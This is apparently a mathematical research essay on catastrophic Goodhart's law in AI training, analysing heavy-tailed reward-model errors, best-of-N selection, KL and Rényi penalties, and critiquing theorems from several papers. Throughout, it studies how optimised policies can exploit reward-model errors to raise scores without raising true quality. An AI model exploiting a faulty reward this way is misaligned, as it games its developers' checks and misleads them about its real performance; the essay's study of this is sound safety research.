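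According to the theorem, the correlation approaches 1 if capability has the heavier tail and approaches zero from below if the error does. In the second case, the theorem gives one formula for the correlation, with a constant C, when γ − β is between 0 and 2, and another, with a constant D, when γ − β is above 2. Both formulas have a minus sign in front, and both constants are positive in the theorem, so the correlation would be negative whenever the error has the heavier tail.

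This can't be right for small gaps. Apart from a positive factor, C is

(γ − 1)/(γ − 2) × (β − 1)/(β − 2) − (γ − 1)/(γ − 3).

With γ = 4.5 and β = 4, the first part is 1.4 × 1.5 = 2.10 and the second is 3.5/1.5 = 2.33, so C is negative and the correlation is positive.

The proof in their appendix shows that C is positive only when γ is greater than β + 1. It uses the fact that (ν − 1)/(ν − 2) falls as ν rises, and compares its value at β with its value at γ − 1. When the gap is below 1, β is the larger of these two numbers, so the same comparison gives the opposite sign. Their paper doesn't contain the following simplification, but in terms of tail exponents the expression equals

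a (a − b − 1) / ((a − 1)(a − 2)(b − 1)).

Every factor except a − b − 1 is positive when both exponents are above 2. So for gaps between 0 and 2, the correlation among the winners is positive when a − b is below 1 and negative when it is above 1, the same boundary as for average capability. Their appendix is consistent with that boundary, since its formula for average capability grows with the threshold when γ − β is between 0 and 1.

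Two opposing effects determine the sign. With a = 3.5, b = 3 and a threshold of 100, exceptional winners score about 140 on average and flukes about 150, because the heavier tail overshoots the threshold by more. This effect links higher scores to lower capability. Among the exceptional winners alone, however, capability varies a lot and the score follows it closely, which links higher scores to higher capability. This second effect is stronger when the gap is below 1.

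The positive correlation is small, about 0.06 in this example if both distributions are Pareto with a minimum of 1, and it goes to zero as the threshold rises. A developer with a few hundred winners could easily measure a correlation of zero or slightly below and conclude that harder selection had stopped working, even though the average was still rising.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang write in their introduction that an error with a thicker power law than capability produces a negative correlation among the top scores. That claim should be limited to gaps above 1. Their comment after the theorem, that the harm arises when the error has a "much thicker tail", is closer to the truth.

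*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025), a follow-up paper, treats the correlation between score and capability separately from average capability. In the "no Goodhart" case, the score stays informative and average capability goes to its maximum. In the "benign" case, the correlation vanishes but average capability still goes to its maximum. In the "weak" case, average capability stays below some level short of the maximum, and in the "strong" case it falls to its minimum.

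For two independent heavy tails, their summary states only that how useful the score is depends on the relative shape of the tails. The calculations above cover the power-law case. If a is no larger than b, there is no Goodhart effect. The effect is benign if a − b is between 0 and 1, and weak if it is 1 or more. A strong effect can't occur while error is independent of capability, because the winners then have at least the pool's average capability.

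### Which tail is heavier in practice

The theorems don't settle whether capability or error has the heavier tail in real AI systems, and people who discuss them informally disagree. One view is that both are extremely heavy-tailed, with tails of about the same order. On this view the theory predicts almost nothing, because it can be used to justify any outcome, from catastrophe to steady improvement.

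The other side replies that independence and a threshold model do give a prediction. Under those assumptions, selection produces an unlimited amount of whichever quantity has the heavier tail and no gain in the other, unless the two tails are very similar. This side expects error to have the heavier tail by default, because Goodhart's law is common in real life, where most measures work only because people watch them and repair them once they stop tracking what matters. Reinforcement learning also often finds ways to exploit a faulty reward and earn very high scores. But the same side accepts that errors might be smaller than differences in true quality if the reward model is as capable as the model it grades and developers keep updating it with new data.

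If capability and error are independent and their exponents differ by less than 1, average capability rises without limit as selection gets harder, whichever tail is heavier. The first view is therefore too pessimistic. The share of exceptional winners is much harder to predict, because a small difference in exponents can determine whether it goes to 0 or 1. Since the average keeps improving as long as the exponents are within 1 of each other, "very similar" exponents can include 2 and 2.9, which describe quite different distributions.

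The case for a heavier error tail is also weaker than it looks. Frequent failures of measures show that large errors happen, but not how common they are compared with equally large differences in capability. A light-tailed error that depends on capability could cause many of the same failures. Even those who expect heavier errors consider it unrealistic to assume that error is independent of capability, and they think the result would depend mostly on how good the outcomes with extreme errors are.

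*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* takes no position on whether capability is heavy-tailed. In its example, a human rates an AI's plans for alignment research, and it is unknown whether the plans' true quality is heavy-tailed. The paper recommends giving the ratings light-tailed errors, which would be safe in either case if the errors were independent. This seems a better goal than changing the tail of capability, because a developer can change how a test works but has much less control over how capability is distributed among the candidates.

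## When error depends on capability

Light-tailed errors protect a developer only if the errors are independent of capability, and in practice they probably aren't. A measure usually tracks its goal well in ordinary cases, and its largest errors tend to come from unusual cases where it stops tracking the goal. Hard selection picks out those cases, so it can fail even when none of the error distributions has a heavy tail.

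A reader makes this objection in a review posted under *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, and gives two examples. Smiling faces normally indicate happy people, but they would indicate very little in a world where lifelike imitations of people far outnumbered real people. An expert can normally judge a research proposal well, but a high rating is no longer evidence of quality if the proposal contains superhumanly clever manipulation. The reviewer doesn't expect errors like these to behave like independent random noise at all.

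*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) names the two problems. Regressional Goodhart is the kind discussed so far, in which selecting for a score also selects for the difference between the score and the goal. Extremal Goodhart happens when candidates with extreme scores differ in kind from the ordinary candidates on which the score was checked. The wiki entry *Goodhart's Law* traces the taxonomy to Garrabrant's December 2017 forum post.

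A simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang gives an example of an extremal failure. An algorithm recommends content to a user for 100 rounds, and the user's stated preferences drift toward whatever they have already seen. The developer's test underestimates the strength of this drift but is otherwise correct. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, which differ only in how far they adjust after each response, test scores have a correlation of 0.8 with true performance. The version with the best test score has a true performance of 986, compared with 56,539 for the best version available. Each version's error follows from a single wrong number in the test, so none of the error is random. Because the model is so simple, El-Mhamdi and Hoang don't treat the result as strong evidence about real systems.

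*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* also says that its independence assumption is false in real life. Complicated or heavily optimised plans probably have larger effects, good or bad, and are harder to evaluate, so large errors would accompany both very high and very low values of V. But some very good plans may be unusually easy to evaluate. For example, a computer can quickly check a formal proof, even a long and brilliant one.

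### A counterexample with normal errors

Drake Thomas, one of Kwa's co-authors, suggested in a discussion of the essay that a weaker condition might replace independence. Catastrophic Goodhart may be impossible if capability is reasonably well behaved and the error has a light tail at every level of capability.

A reply offered a counterexample. Let V be normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If V is between −1 and 1, the error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4. Otherwise the error is zero. The test is unbiased at every level of capability, and the error never has a heavy tail. The reply guessed that the average capability of candidates scoring above a threshold t goes to 0 as t grows, so selection would gain nothing.

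That guess is wrong, although the example is still worrying. Almost everyone with a very high score does come from the noisy band. To score 10 without error, a candidate would have to be 10 standard deviations above average, whereas a candidate in the band needs an error of only about 5 of its own standard deviations. But selection continues to work inside the band. With an error variance of 4, the density of the error needed to reach a score s from capability v is proportional to

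e^(−(s − v)²/8) = e^(−s²/8) × e^(sv/4) × e^(−v²/8).

As s grows, the factor e^(sv/4) puts nearly all the weight on the largest v in the band, so the limit is 1, the top of the band. The example shows that capability doesn't always grow without limit, but it doesn't disprove Thomas's suggestion, because 1 is still above the pool average of 0.

Changing the range of V in which errors occur fixes the counterexample. The limit is 0, the pool average, if errors occur only when V is between −1 and 0, and −1 if they occur only when V is between −2 and −1. For each version, the table gives a candidate's expected capability at a given score.

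| Score | Noisy from −1 to 1 | Noisy from −1 to 0 | Noisy from −2 to −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 1.10 | 1.64 |
| 4 | 0.29 | −0.28 | −0.51 |
| 10 | 0.56 | −0.28 | −1.22 |
| 100 | 0.96 | −0.04 | −1.04 |
| Limit | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The last column is also a solution to an exercise in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, which is to find an unbiased evaluator that makes strong selection worse than a random pick. In that version the test looks best at a score of 2, because it is exact for everyone except a fairly small group of weak candidates. But those candidates get nearly all the highest scores.

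A more accurate test can also make selection worse. If every candidate had an error with variance 4, independent of V, expected capability would be a fifth of the score, or 2 at a score of 10. In the first version above, the developer removed all the error for candidates outside the band, and expected capability at a score of 10 dropped to 0.56. Under independence, selection works partly because the test overestimates strong candidates as often as ordinary ones, so the highest scores go to strong candidates who are also overestimated. Without that error, strong candidates score below ordinary ones whom the test still greatly overestimates.

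### Spread matters more than capability

Gui and colleagues prove a general version of this for bounded capability V. They assume that the error is normal with mean zero at every level of capability, and that its standard deviation σ(v) is continuous in v and largest at a single level. As the score grows, expected capability approaches that level. If that level is below the average capability, selecting for a high enough score gives lower expected capability than picking at random.

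The logarithm of the density of the error needed for a score s is, apart from smaller terms,

−s² / (2σ(v)²) + s v / σ(v)².

The spread affects the first term, which grows like s². Extra capability affects only the second term, which grows like s. At a high enough score, a candidate is therefore more likely to come from a group with even slightly noisier scores than from a less noisy group, however large the difference in capability. If several levels share the largest spread, their s² terms are equal and the second term favors the most capable level. This is why the limits in the table are at the top of each band.

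Gui and colleagues also consider a score that multiplies capability by a random factor, U = V(1 + noise), so the error's spread is proportional to the size of V. This roughly fits ambitious plans that are hard to evaluate whether they turn out very well or very badly. If the worst possible outcome is further from zero than the best one, best-of-N ends up selecting the worst outcome.

In 12 simulated settings, the spread of the noise varied with capability, which was spread evenly around 0 with standard deviation 1. In the six settings where the noise increased with capability, the winner's average capability was still at its highest at N = 512, the largest number tried. In four of the six settings where the noise decreased with capability, it clearly fell before then. The largest fall was 1.94 standard deviations and put the winner below a random pick on average. One of the failing settings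 had a rank accuracy of 0.828, so a developer who checked only how well the score ordered candidates overall could have approved the score.

### Right and wrong answers

The most direct application is to questions with right or wrong answers. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, treat best-of-N as a comparison between the highest-scoring right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one, where the answer with the higher score is selected. If a model answers correctly with probability p, these two are the top scorers among about Np right answers and N(1 − p) wrong ones.

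Suppose a reward model's scores are normally distributed among right answers and among wrong answers. The highest of N scores in either group is roughly the group's mean plus √(2 ln N) times its standard deviation. Since √(2 ln N) grows without limit, the group with the larger standard deviation eventually has the highest score, whatever the means are. If that group is the wrong answers, the chance that the top-scoring answer is right goes to zero as N grows. If the standard deviations are equal, the group with the higher mean has the highest score in the limit.

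Going from one attempt to two improves accuracy exactly when right answers have the higher mean score. So if right answers score higher on average but wrong answers have the larger spread, accuracy first rises with N and then falls. If a reward model instead scores wrong answers higher on average, best-of-N can reduce accuracy at first and still become nearly perfect at large N, provided that right answers have the larger spread.

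Let d be the amount by which the right answers' mean is higher, and s the amount by which the wrong answers' standard deviation is larger. Setting the two highest scores equal gives a crossover at

N* = e^(d²/(2s²)).

For d = 1 and s = 0.3 this is e^5.56, or about 260 samples. The formula is very sensitive to s, which a developer has to estimate from data. With s = 0.5, N* is about 7, and with s = 0.2 it is about 270,000.

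Yano and colleagues describe N* as a rough scale, not the exact best N, and the difference can be large. If scores have a standard deviation of 1 for right answers and 1.3 for wrong ones, and half of all answers are right, numerical integration puts the best N at around 15, where the chosen answer is right about 71% of the time. At N = 260, where the formula puts the crossover, accuracy has already fallen to 64%. It drops to 50%, the same as a random pick, at around 3,500 and to about 15% at a million. In Yano and colleagues' own simulations with normal scores, however, the formula agreed well with the best N.

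A reward model can need many more samples than an exact checker even when its chance of choosing a wrong answer goes to zero. If N answers are sampled and each is right with probability p, an exact checker fails only when none of them is right, and the chance of that falls exponentially, like e^(−Np). If a reward model's scores are normally distributed, with a larger spread among right answers than wrong ones, its chance of choosing a wrong answer falls only about as fast as a power of N.

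Yano and colleagues used an existing collection of 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 combinations of problem and model, with problems from mathematics, formal proof and programming benchmarks. They scored the answers with six reward models and simulated best-of-N a thousand times at each N. Right answers had higher average scores across the settings. The scores of wrong answers often had the larger variance, with one reward model as the main exception. As N grew, accuracy often rose much more slowly than it would have with an exact checker, and in some settings it levelled off or fell.

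They take the larger variance of wrong answers as a sign that this kind of failure is common in practice. Variance by itself is weak evidence for that, because it reflects unusually low scores as well as unusually high ones. Wrong answers probably range from near misses to nonsense. A long tail of low-scoring nonsense would increase their variance, but best-of-N would never select it. The crossover can also lie far beyond any N that a developer would use. Gui and colleagues studied 65 combinations of task and learned reward model with 32 answers per question, and found few failures, all of them in code generation. The two findings are compatible, since 32 answers sample much less of the tail than 10,000 do.

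Even when scores follow power laws, best-of-N keeps improving if the scores of right answers have a heavier tail than those of wrong answers. A developer who measured the tail of all the scores together, without knowing which answers were right, couldn't distinguish this case from one where best-of-N fails.

### How bad it can get

If error is independent of capability, the average capability of those selected by score is never worse than the average of the pool, however strict the selection. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that without independence it can be worse by any amount. In their example, the error has mean zero and the same variance at every level of capability, yet the average capability of those selected falls to minus infinity as selection gets stricter.

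In their example, −V follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, so capability is at most 0 and averages −1. The error at capability v has a power-law tail with exponent 3 + 1/(1 − v), which is 4 for the best candidates, 3.5 at v = −1, and approaches 3 as capability falls. To keep the test unbiased, they balance the large positive errors with some probability of a fixed negative one, and they scale the errors to have the same variance at every capability. Because the error is uncorrelated with capability, the correlation between score and capability is the same as it would be if the two were independent, and it can be arbitrarily close to 1. Checking the mean and variance of the error at each level of capability would also reveal no problem.

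A rough calculation shows how fast this happens. For a high threshold t, measured in units of the typical error, the number of winners with capability v is proportional to

e^v × t^(−1/(1 − v)).

The first factor makes very bad candidates rare, and the second makes them more likely to pass. The product is largest where 1 − v = √(ln t), so the most common capability among the winners is about 1 − √(ln t). For a threshold a million times the typical error, this capability is only about −2.7. It falls without limit as the threshold rises, but extremely slowly, and the result is more useful as a warning about high correlations than as a forecast.

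### A power law made of light-tailed errors

Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example in which capability falls to its minimum much faster. Capability is exponential with mean 1, so its minimum is 0. The error is always at least η, and for x above η,

P(X > x, given V = v) = exp(−v [(x/η)^a − 1]).

If a is at least 1, the error distribution at every capability v above zero is light-tailed. Errors are small for capable candidates and large for candidates with V near zero. Averaging over the whole pool gives P(X > x) = (x/η)^(−a), an exact power law with tail exponent a. The quoted exponent is that of the density, b = a + 1. A developer who plotted all the errors together would see a power law, which would hide the light tail at each level of capability.

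They prove that the average capability of candidates above a high threshold t is approximately (η/t)^a. This approaches zero as t grows, so it is a case of the strong Goodhart effect, which cannot occur when error is independent of capability. It falls faster when a is larger. At t = 100η, average capability is about 0.0001 for a = 2 and 0.000001 for a = 3. They conclude that a lighter error tail makes the damage worse, the opposite of what happens under independence.

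This conclusion depends on measuring selection by the threshold. The fraction of candidates that pass a high threshold is also approximately (η/t)^a, so if a developer keeps a very small fraction α of the pool, the average capability of that group is about α, whatever the tail exponent is. This happens because the errors for different exponents are the same random quantity raised to different powers, so changing the exponent changes the size of the errors but not their order. A lighter tail lowers average capability at a threshold of 100η because fewer candidates reach it. For someone who picks the best of N candidates, the tail exponent makes almost no difference in this example.

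The same caution applies to their results for capability and error that are both normal but correlated. If capability has variance 1, the error has variance 0.25 and their covariance is −0.2, each extra point on a high threshold raises average capability by about 0.94 points, compared with 0.8 under independence. However, a developer who keeps the top 1% does slightly worse than under independence, because the correlation between score and capability drops from 0.89 to 0.87. In this normal case, strong selection lowers average capability only if the score is negatively correlated with capability across the whole pool, which an ordinary check would find.

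### Overoptimised reward models

The best-known early measurement of this kind of failure is in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023). People had often seen that training too hard against a reward model makes the results worse, but measuring this carefully requires many human judgements, which are expensive. Gao and colleagues used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of humans. They trained a second reward model, the proxy, on data labelled by the gold-standard model, then optimised against the proxy and scored the results with the gold-standard model. The gold-standard score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising.

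Kwa and colleagues attribute the fall to error that depends on capability. That is plausible, but a rise followed by a fall doesn't prove it, since independent power-law errors also produce that pattern. A result below the starting level would be much stronger evidence, because independent errors can't produce it.

One of Gui and colleagues' experiments meets this stricter test. They generated 256 answers to each of 500 mathematics problems and scored them with a reward model called Tulu, giving it either the question and answer or the answer alone. With the question included, the top 1% of answers by score were right 5.4 percentage points more often than the average answer to the same problem. With the answer alone, they were right 3.1 points less often than average, the best N fell from 64 to 4, and accuracy at N = 256 was about 6 points below its peak. Independent errors can't explain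 a top group that is worse than average, so some property of wrong answers must have earned high scores when Tulu was given the answer alone. However, nobody would normally deploy a reward model this way, and the failure did not occur when Gui and colleagues kept the normal format and masked the question.

### What the tails still decide

If capability has a heavier tail than error, a high enough threshold selects mostly highly capable candidates, even when error depends on capability. Suppose capability V satisfies P(V > x) ≈ A x^(−a) and error X, taken across all candidates, satisfies P(|X| > x) ≈ B x^(−b), with b > a. A candidate passes if its score V + X exceeds t. A candidate with V below t/2 can pass only if its error is above t/2, which happens with probability at most about B(t/2)^(−b). A candidate with V above 2t passes unless its error is below −t, which is much rarer than V above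 2t when t is large, so the overall chance of passing is at least about A(2t)^(−a). The share of passing candidates with V below t/2 is therefore at most about the ratio of these two bounds, which shrinks like t^(−(b−a)) as t grows.

This argument allows the error to depend on capability in any way. With a = 2, b = 4 and both constants equal to 1, at most about 0.6% of the candidates who score above 100 have a capability below 50, even if an adversary decides which candidates get the large errors. The same argument covers a power law in capability with normal or other light-tailed errors.

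None of the failures above meets this condition. Capability is bounded, normal or exponential in each of them, and where it has no upper limit, the error has the heavier tail. In such cases the thickness of the error tail doesn't determine the outcome by itself, because large errors help selection when they occur among capable candidates but ruin it when they occur among weak ones. A developer has to compare the error tails at different levels of capability, which requires knowing the true capability of some candidates with extreme scores.

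This guarantee never applies when answers are either right or wrong, because capability then takes only two values and has no tail. It could apply when a developer chooses among whole models, if capability across models follows a power law with a heavier tail than the test's errors.

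## KL penalties and best-of-N sampling under heavy tails

Developers use the KL penalty, whose strength is set by β, to keep a language model near outputs on which its reward model is most likely to be right. Kwa and colleagues note that developers often adjust β during training to keep the KL divergence near a target. The penalty also protects skills that the reward model doesn't measure. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, take a small divergence to mean that the trained model has kept most of the base model's capabilities.

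If scores are light-tailed, a small divergence also limits how far the average score can rise. Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, considers scores whose tails under the base model are no heavier than those of a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. A policy, meaning a model's rule for producing outputs, can then raise the average score by at most σ√(2D) at a divergence of D nats. If the scores are exactly normal, shifting the whole distribution reaches this limit. A shift of 10 standard deviations requires 10²/2 = 50 nats, and a divergence of 0.02 nats allows a shift of only 0.2 standard deviations.

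Gao and colleagues found that reward-model scores rise roughly with the square root of the KL divergence. Mroueh argues that the tails of the base model's scores determine this rate, so a better training algorithm couldn't exceed it.

### A high score for almost no divergence

When the base model's scores are heavy-tailed, a cap on KL divergence no longer limits the mean score. Kwa and colleagues prove (Theorem 1) that if those scores also have a finite mean, then for any target score and any positive KL budget, however small, some distribution has a mean above the target and a divergence from the base model below the budget.

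Suppose that P(U > x) = x^(−3) for x above 1, which gives a mean of 1.5. One output in 10¹² scores above 10,000, and those outputs average 15,000. Now raise their total probability to one in a thousand, and scale every other output down slightly to make room. The mean score rises by 0.001 × 15,000 = 15. The divergence is

0.001 × ln(10⁹) + 0.999 × ln(0.999) ≈ 0.0207 − 0.0010 ≈ 0.02 nats.

The standard deviation of these scores is 0.87, so the mean has risen by 17 standard deviations. The same rise in normally distributed scores would require a KL divergence of 150 nats.

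The trade-off improves further into the tail. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, increasing the probability of exceeding a threshold t to t^(−0.8). The table applies the same rule to the power law above.

| Threshold | Chance of exceeding it, before | Chance after | Rise in mean score | Divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁴ | 10⁻¹² | 6 in 10,000 | 9.5 | 0.012 |
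| 10⁸ | 10⁻²⁴ | 4 in 10 million | 60 | 0.000016 |
| 10¹² | 10⁻³⁶ | 2.5 in 10 billion | 380 | 0.000000015 |

The proof works for every heavy tail, not just power laws. Give the outputs above t a total probability of c/t, for some constant c. The mean then rises by about c or more, and the divergence is at most about

(c/t) × ln(1 / P(U > t)).

If the probability of a score above t is e^(−t), its negative logarithm equals t and the KL divergence stays near c nats. For a normally distributed score, the negative logarithm is about t²/2, so the KL divergence grows with t. If the tail is heavy, the negative logarithm grows more slowly than t, and the KL divergence goes to zero.

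Theorem 2 shows that for a light-tailed score, a bounded KL divergence allows only a bounded rise in the mean, and the rise goes to zero as the divergence does. For an exponential score with mean 1, a divergence of 0.02 nats can raise the mean by about 0.21, only slightly more than for a normal score.

Theorem 3 extends the first result to language models. A model writes text by adding one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time to the end, and the reward model scores only the finished text. Kwa and colleagues reweight whole texts by a factor that depends only on the score, so the divergence between the original and reweighted distributions of texts equals the divergence between the corresponding distributions of scores. They then derive the next-token probabilities that would generate the reweighted texts. Any model that could represent those probabilities would have the high average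 score and the tiny divergence.

These results hold even if error depends on capability. If capability is light-tailed, Theorem 2 applies to capability itself, so a policy with almost no divergence from the base model has almost the same average capability, and the extra score must be error. If capability is also heavy-tailed, the outputs above t contain the same mixture that a score threshold selects. So when capability and error follow independent power laws and capability has the heavier tail, most of the extra score comes from capability.

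### Whether training would find such a policy

Kwa and colleagues prove that these policies exist, but not that training finds them. Under a heavy tail, the penalised objective has no maximum at any β, so the result depends on how training proceeds. They think training is more likely to keep increasing both score and divergence, in which case capability might grow too. These policies may also be hard to find in practice. In the example above, an algorithm that learns from its own samples would need about 10¹² of them to see one output above 10,000, unless milder errors led it there step by step.

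They are more worried about training that holds the divergence at a fixed value. In their toy model, an AI can adjust the quality of its answers, how often it exploits the reward model, and how large an error it exploits. Once the average score is high, lowering quality frees up divergence and reduces the score only slightly, while exploiting the reward model less often reduces the score a lot. They therefore expect capability to end up near the base model's level.

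Suppose an output's score is the sum of its capability and an independent error. Under the base policy, capability is normal with standard deviation 1, and one output in 10¹² has an error of 15,000, while the rest have none. The new policy's KL divergence from the base policy is limited to one nat. Without the errors, the best policy would raise average capability by √2, or about 1.4 standard deviations. With them, the policy with the highest average score produces a faulty output about 4% of the time and raises average capability by only 0.0016.

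A similar problem arises if the developer applies a bounded function to the average score and then subtracts the divergence. Policies with rare extreme outputs can bring that function arbitrarily close to its maximum with almost no divergence, so diverging further to improve answers would only lower the objective. Bounding the reward for each output would prevent this, though it can distort the goal when real outcomes are heavy-tailed.

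### Exponential errors and Theorem 4

Theorem 4, the optimistic counterpart, states that if capability V and error X are both light-tailed, capability has no upper limit and the score U = V + X is continuous, then the average capability of the optimal policy grows without limit as β falls to zero. The statement omits the assumption that capability and error are independent, which Kwa and colleagues add in their discussion. The theorem needs this assumption because if V is normal and X = −2V, then U = −V, and training drives capability down.

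Independence isn't enough either, as the following calculation, which isn't in the paper, shows. When an optimal policy exists, it multiplies the base probability of each output by a factor proportional to e^(U/β). Since U = V + X, this factor is e^(λV) × e^(λX), where λ = 1/β. If V and X are independent under the base policy, the two parts change only the distributions of V and X, respectively.

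If V is normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the error X is exponential with rate r, so that P(X > x) = e^(−rx), then the first factor moves the mean of V from 0 to λ. The second lowers the rate of the error from r to r − λ, which raises its mean to 1/(r − λ). The new rate must be positive, so λ, which is the average capability of the optimal policy, is always below r.

With r = 1, lowering β from 2 to 1.25 and then to 1.01 raises average capability from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.99, and average error from 2 to 5 to 101. When β is 1 or less, no policy is optimal, because larger errors alone can raise the score by more than the penalty, without limit. The theorem's limit as β goes to zero therefore doesn't exist for this error. Average capability levels off at the same ceiling, r, as a score threshold rises.

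The proof in the paper's appendix doesn't rule this case out. Its last step assumes that one term is infinite, but that term is half of the quantity the proof is meant to show is infinite.

The conclusion holds if capability and error both have tails thinner than every exponential, as normal variables do. If both are exponential, the average of the one with the lower rate grows without limit first. If error has the lower rate r and capability has the higher rate q, average capability stays below 1/(q − r). A developer who relies on a KL penalty therefore needs more than evidence that errors are light-tailed in the usual sense.

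### Best-of-N depends only on ranks

Best-of-N sampling can't concentrate on rare outputs in the same way. To see what it does, rank all the outputs that the base model could give to a prompt by score, from u = 0 at the bottom to u = 1 at the top, and let g(u) be the average capability of outputs at rank u. An output at rank u wins if the other N − 1 all rank below it, which has probability u^(N−1), and any of the N could be the winner. So, if ties have probability zero,

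expected capability of the winner = ∫₀¹ g(u) × N u^(N−1) du.

Gui and colleagues treat this formula as standard and build their analysis on it. As N grows, the weight N u^(N−1) concentrates on the highest-scoring outputs. With N = 64, the selected output comes from the top 1% 47% of the time.

Suppose a grader ranks answers perfectly except at the very top. Capability rises evenly with rank from 0 to 0.99, but the top 1% of answers by score have capability 0. The average capability is 0.49. The expected capability of the best of N answers by score is N/(N + 1) × 0.99^(N+1), which is 0.81 for the best of 10 and 0.36 for the best of 100. The best of 100 is therefore worse on average than a random pick, even though the grader is right about 99% of the answers.

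Gui and colleagues also derive the value of one more sample. A new sample changes the result only if it beats the current winner, and capability then changes by the difference in g between the two ranks. They show that, as N grows, the winner's expected capability can't change direction more often than g does. In the example, g rises and then drops once, so expected capability has a single peak, at N = 9 and 10. However, a small sample gives almost no information about the extreme top. If two graders differ only in the top 0.01% of ranks, their best-of-32 results differ by at most 0.3% of the range of capability.

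The formula uses only the ranks of the scores, so cubing or exponentiating every score leaves every winner the same. With a KL penalty, the size of each score matters too, because the factor e^(U/β) depends on it. If a developer replaces a normal score with its exponential, the new score is log-normal and Theorem 1 applies, but best-of-N picks the same answers as before. Rescaling U also changes the error X = U − V, so the tail of X can change while the performance of best-of-N stays the same.

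The ranks determine the divergence too. If no two outputs tie, best-of-N turns an even spread over ranks into the density N u^(N−1), and the KL divergence between the two is

ln N − (N − 1)/N.

The usual formula for the KL divergence of best-of-N sampling from the base model, ln N − (N − 1)/N, gives 1.4 nats for N = 10, 3.6 for 100 and 12.8 for a million. Beirami and colleagues prove that this formula, which many papers treated as exact for language models, is only an upper bound. In their counterexample, a model gives one of two answers with equal probability. Best-of-N can at most make the better answer certain, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact when every output is very unlikely. If no output has a probability above δ, the gap between the formula and the true divergence is at most 2N(N − 1)δ. This condition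 usually fits long answers better than short ones. Mroueh extends the bound to continuous outputs and shows that it is exact when scores are continuous and no two outputs have the same score.

### Heavy tails short of a power law

Best-of-N sampling makes an output at most N times as likely. In the power-law example, one output in 10¹² scored above 10,000. To raise that chance to one in a thousand, a developer would need to take the best of a billion samples, at a divergence of 19.7 nats instead of 0.02.

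*Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) works out what this implies for sub-Weibull tails. A score's tail is sub-Weibull if it falls at least as fast as 2e^(−(x/K)^θ) for some constant K. The normal distribution has θ = 2 and the exponential has θ = 1. Values of θ below 1 allow heavy tails, but the class excludes power laws and the log-normal for every positive θ.

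They first show that a KL budget fails to limit the expected score even here. Suppose we draw n scores whose tail is e^(−x^θ), with θ below 1, and pick the highest with probability c/ln n and a random one otherwise. As n grows, the information the choice carries about the scores, measured with KL divergence, stays near c, but the expected score of the pick grows at least as fast as (ln n)^(1/θ − 1), which is ln n for θ = 1/2.

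For best-of-N, they prove that when N is large, the average score rises by at most a constant times (ln N)^(1/θ). They conclude that best-of-N avoids severe catastrophic Goodhart when scores are sub-Weibull.

This conclusion applies only to the score and does not guarantee any gain in capability. Gui and colleagues prove that if capability is bounded and independent of an error whose density is proportional to e^(−|x|^θ) with θ below 1, the winner's expected capability returns to the pool average as N goes to infinity. In that limit, best-of-N can therefore select only for error, even though the score stays under control.

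Under a true power law with tail exponent a, the average top score grows like N^(1/a), or roughly e^(D/a) at a divergence of D nats. This is much faster than any power of ln N, and the bound of Zhang and colleagues doesn't apply. The average top score is still finite for any fixed N if the mean is finite. The highest of N scores is never larger than the sum of their absolute values, so its average is at most N times the average absolute score. Unlike the policies in Theorem 1, best-of-N can increase the probability of any one output by at most a factor of N, even under a power law.

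### Other divergences

KL divergence charges little for rare extreme outputs because it averages the logarithm of the probability ratio over the new policy's outputs. If an output is a billion times more likely than before but still appears only once in a thousand, it adds about 0.02 nats. Zhang and colleagues propose to penalise the Rényi divergence of some order α above 1 instead. For a new policy P and a base policy Q, it is

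D_α = ln(E[(P/Q)^(α−1)]) / (α − 1),

where the average is over outputs drawn from P. It approaches the KL divergence as α goes to 1. As α goes to infinity, it approaches the logarithm of the largest ratio.

The next table compares two policies for the score with tail x^(−3). Both raise the mean score by about 15. One produces scores above 10,000 once in a thousand outputs, and the other picks the best of 1,800 samples.

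| Measure, in nats | Rare extreme outputs | Best of 1,800 |
|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | 0.02 | 6.5 |
| Rényi divergence of order 2 | 13.8 | 6.8 |
| Logarithm of the largest ratio | 20.7 | 7.5 |

The first policy's KL divergence is over 300 times smaller than the second's, but its values on the other two measures are at least twice as large.

A limit on Rényi divergence also changes the form of the best policy. Under a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies each output's base probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its score U. Zhang and colleagues show that under a Rényi limit, this factor is normally proportional to (U − t)^(1/(α−1)) for scores above some cutoff t, and zero below it. With α = 2, the factor grows only linearly above the cutoff.

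Their bounds on the average score again assume sub-Weibull tails, but the form of the best policy requires only that the average of |U|^(α/(α−1)) is finite. For a power law this means

α > a/(a − 1).

When the tail exponent a is above α/(α − 1), Hölder's inequality (a standard bound on the average of a product) limits the average score at any given Rényi divergence of order α, although the limit grows exponentially with the divergence. A tail exponent of 3 requires an order above 1.5, and an exponent of 1.5 requires an order above 3. When a is below α/(α − 1), the method of Theorem 1 works again, and a policy can raise its average score without limit by putting a little more probability far out in the tail. A developer who chooses α therefore needs a lower bound on the tail exponent.

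Replacing KL divergence with total variation, the amount of probability that the policy moves, would make the problem worse. Moving 0.1% of the probability gives a total variation of 0.001 wherever it goes, so the average score can rise without limit even when scores are normally distributed. The method in *Best-of-Tails* (2026) instead adapts its selection rule to an estimate of each prompt's score tail.

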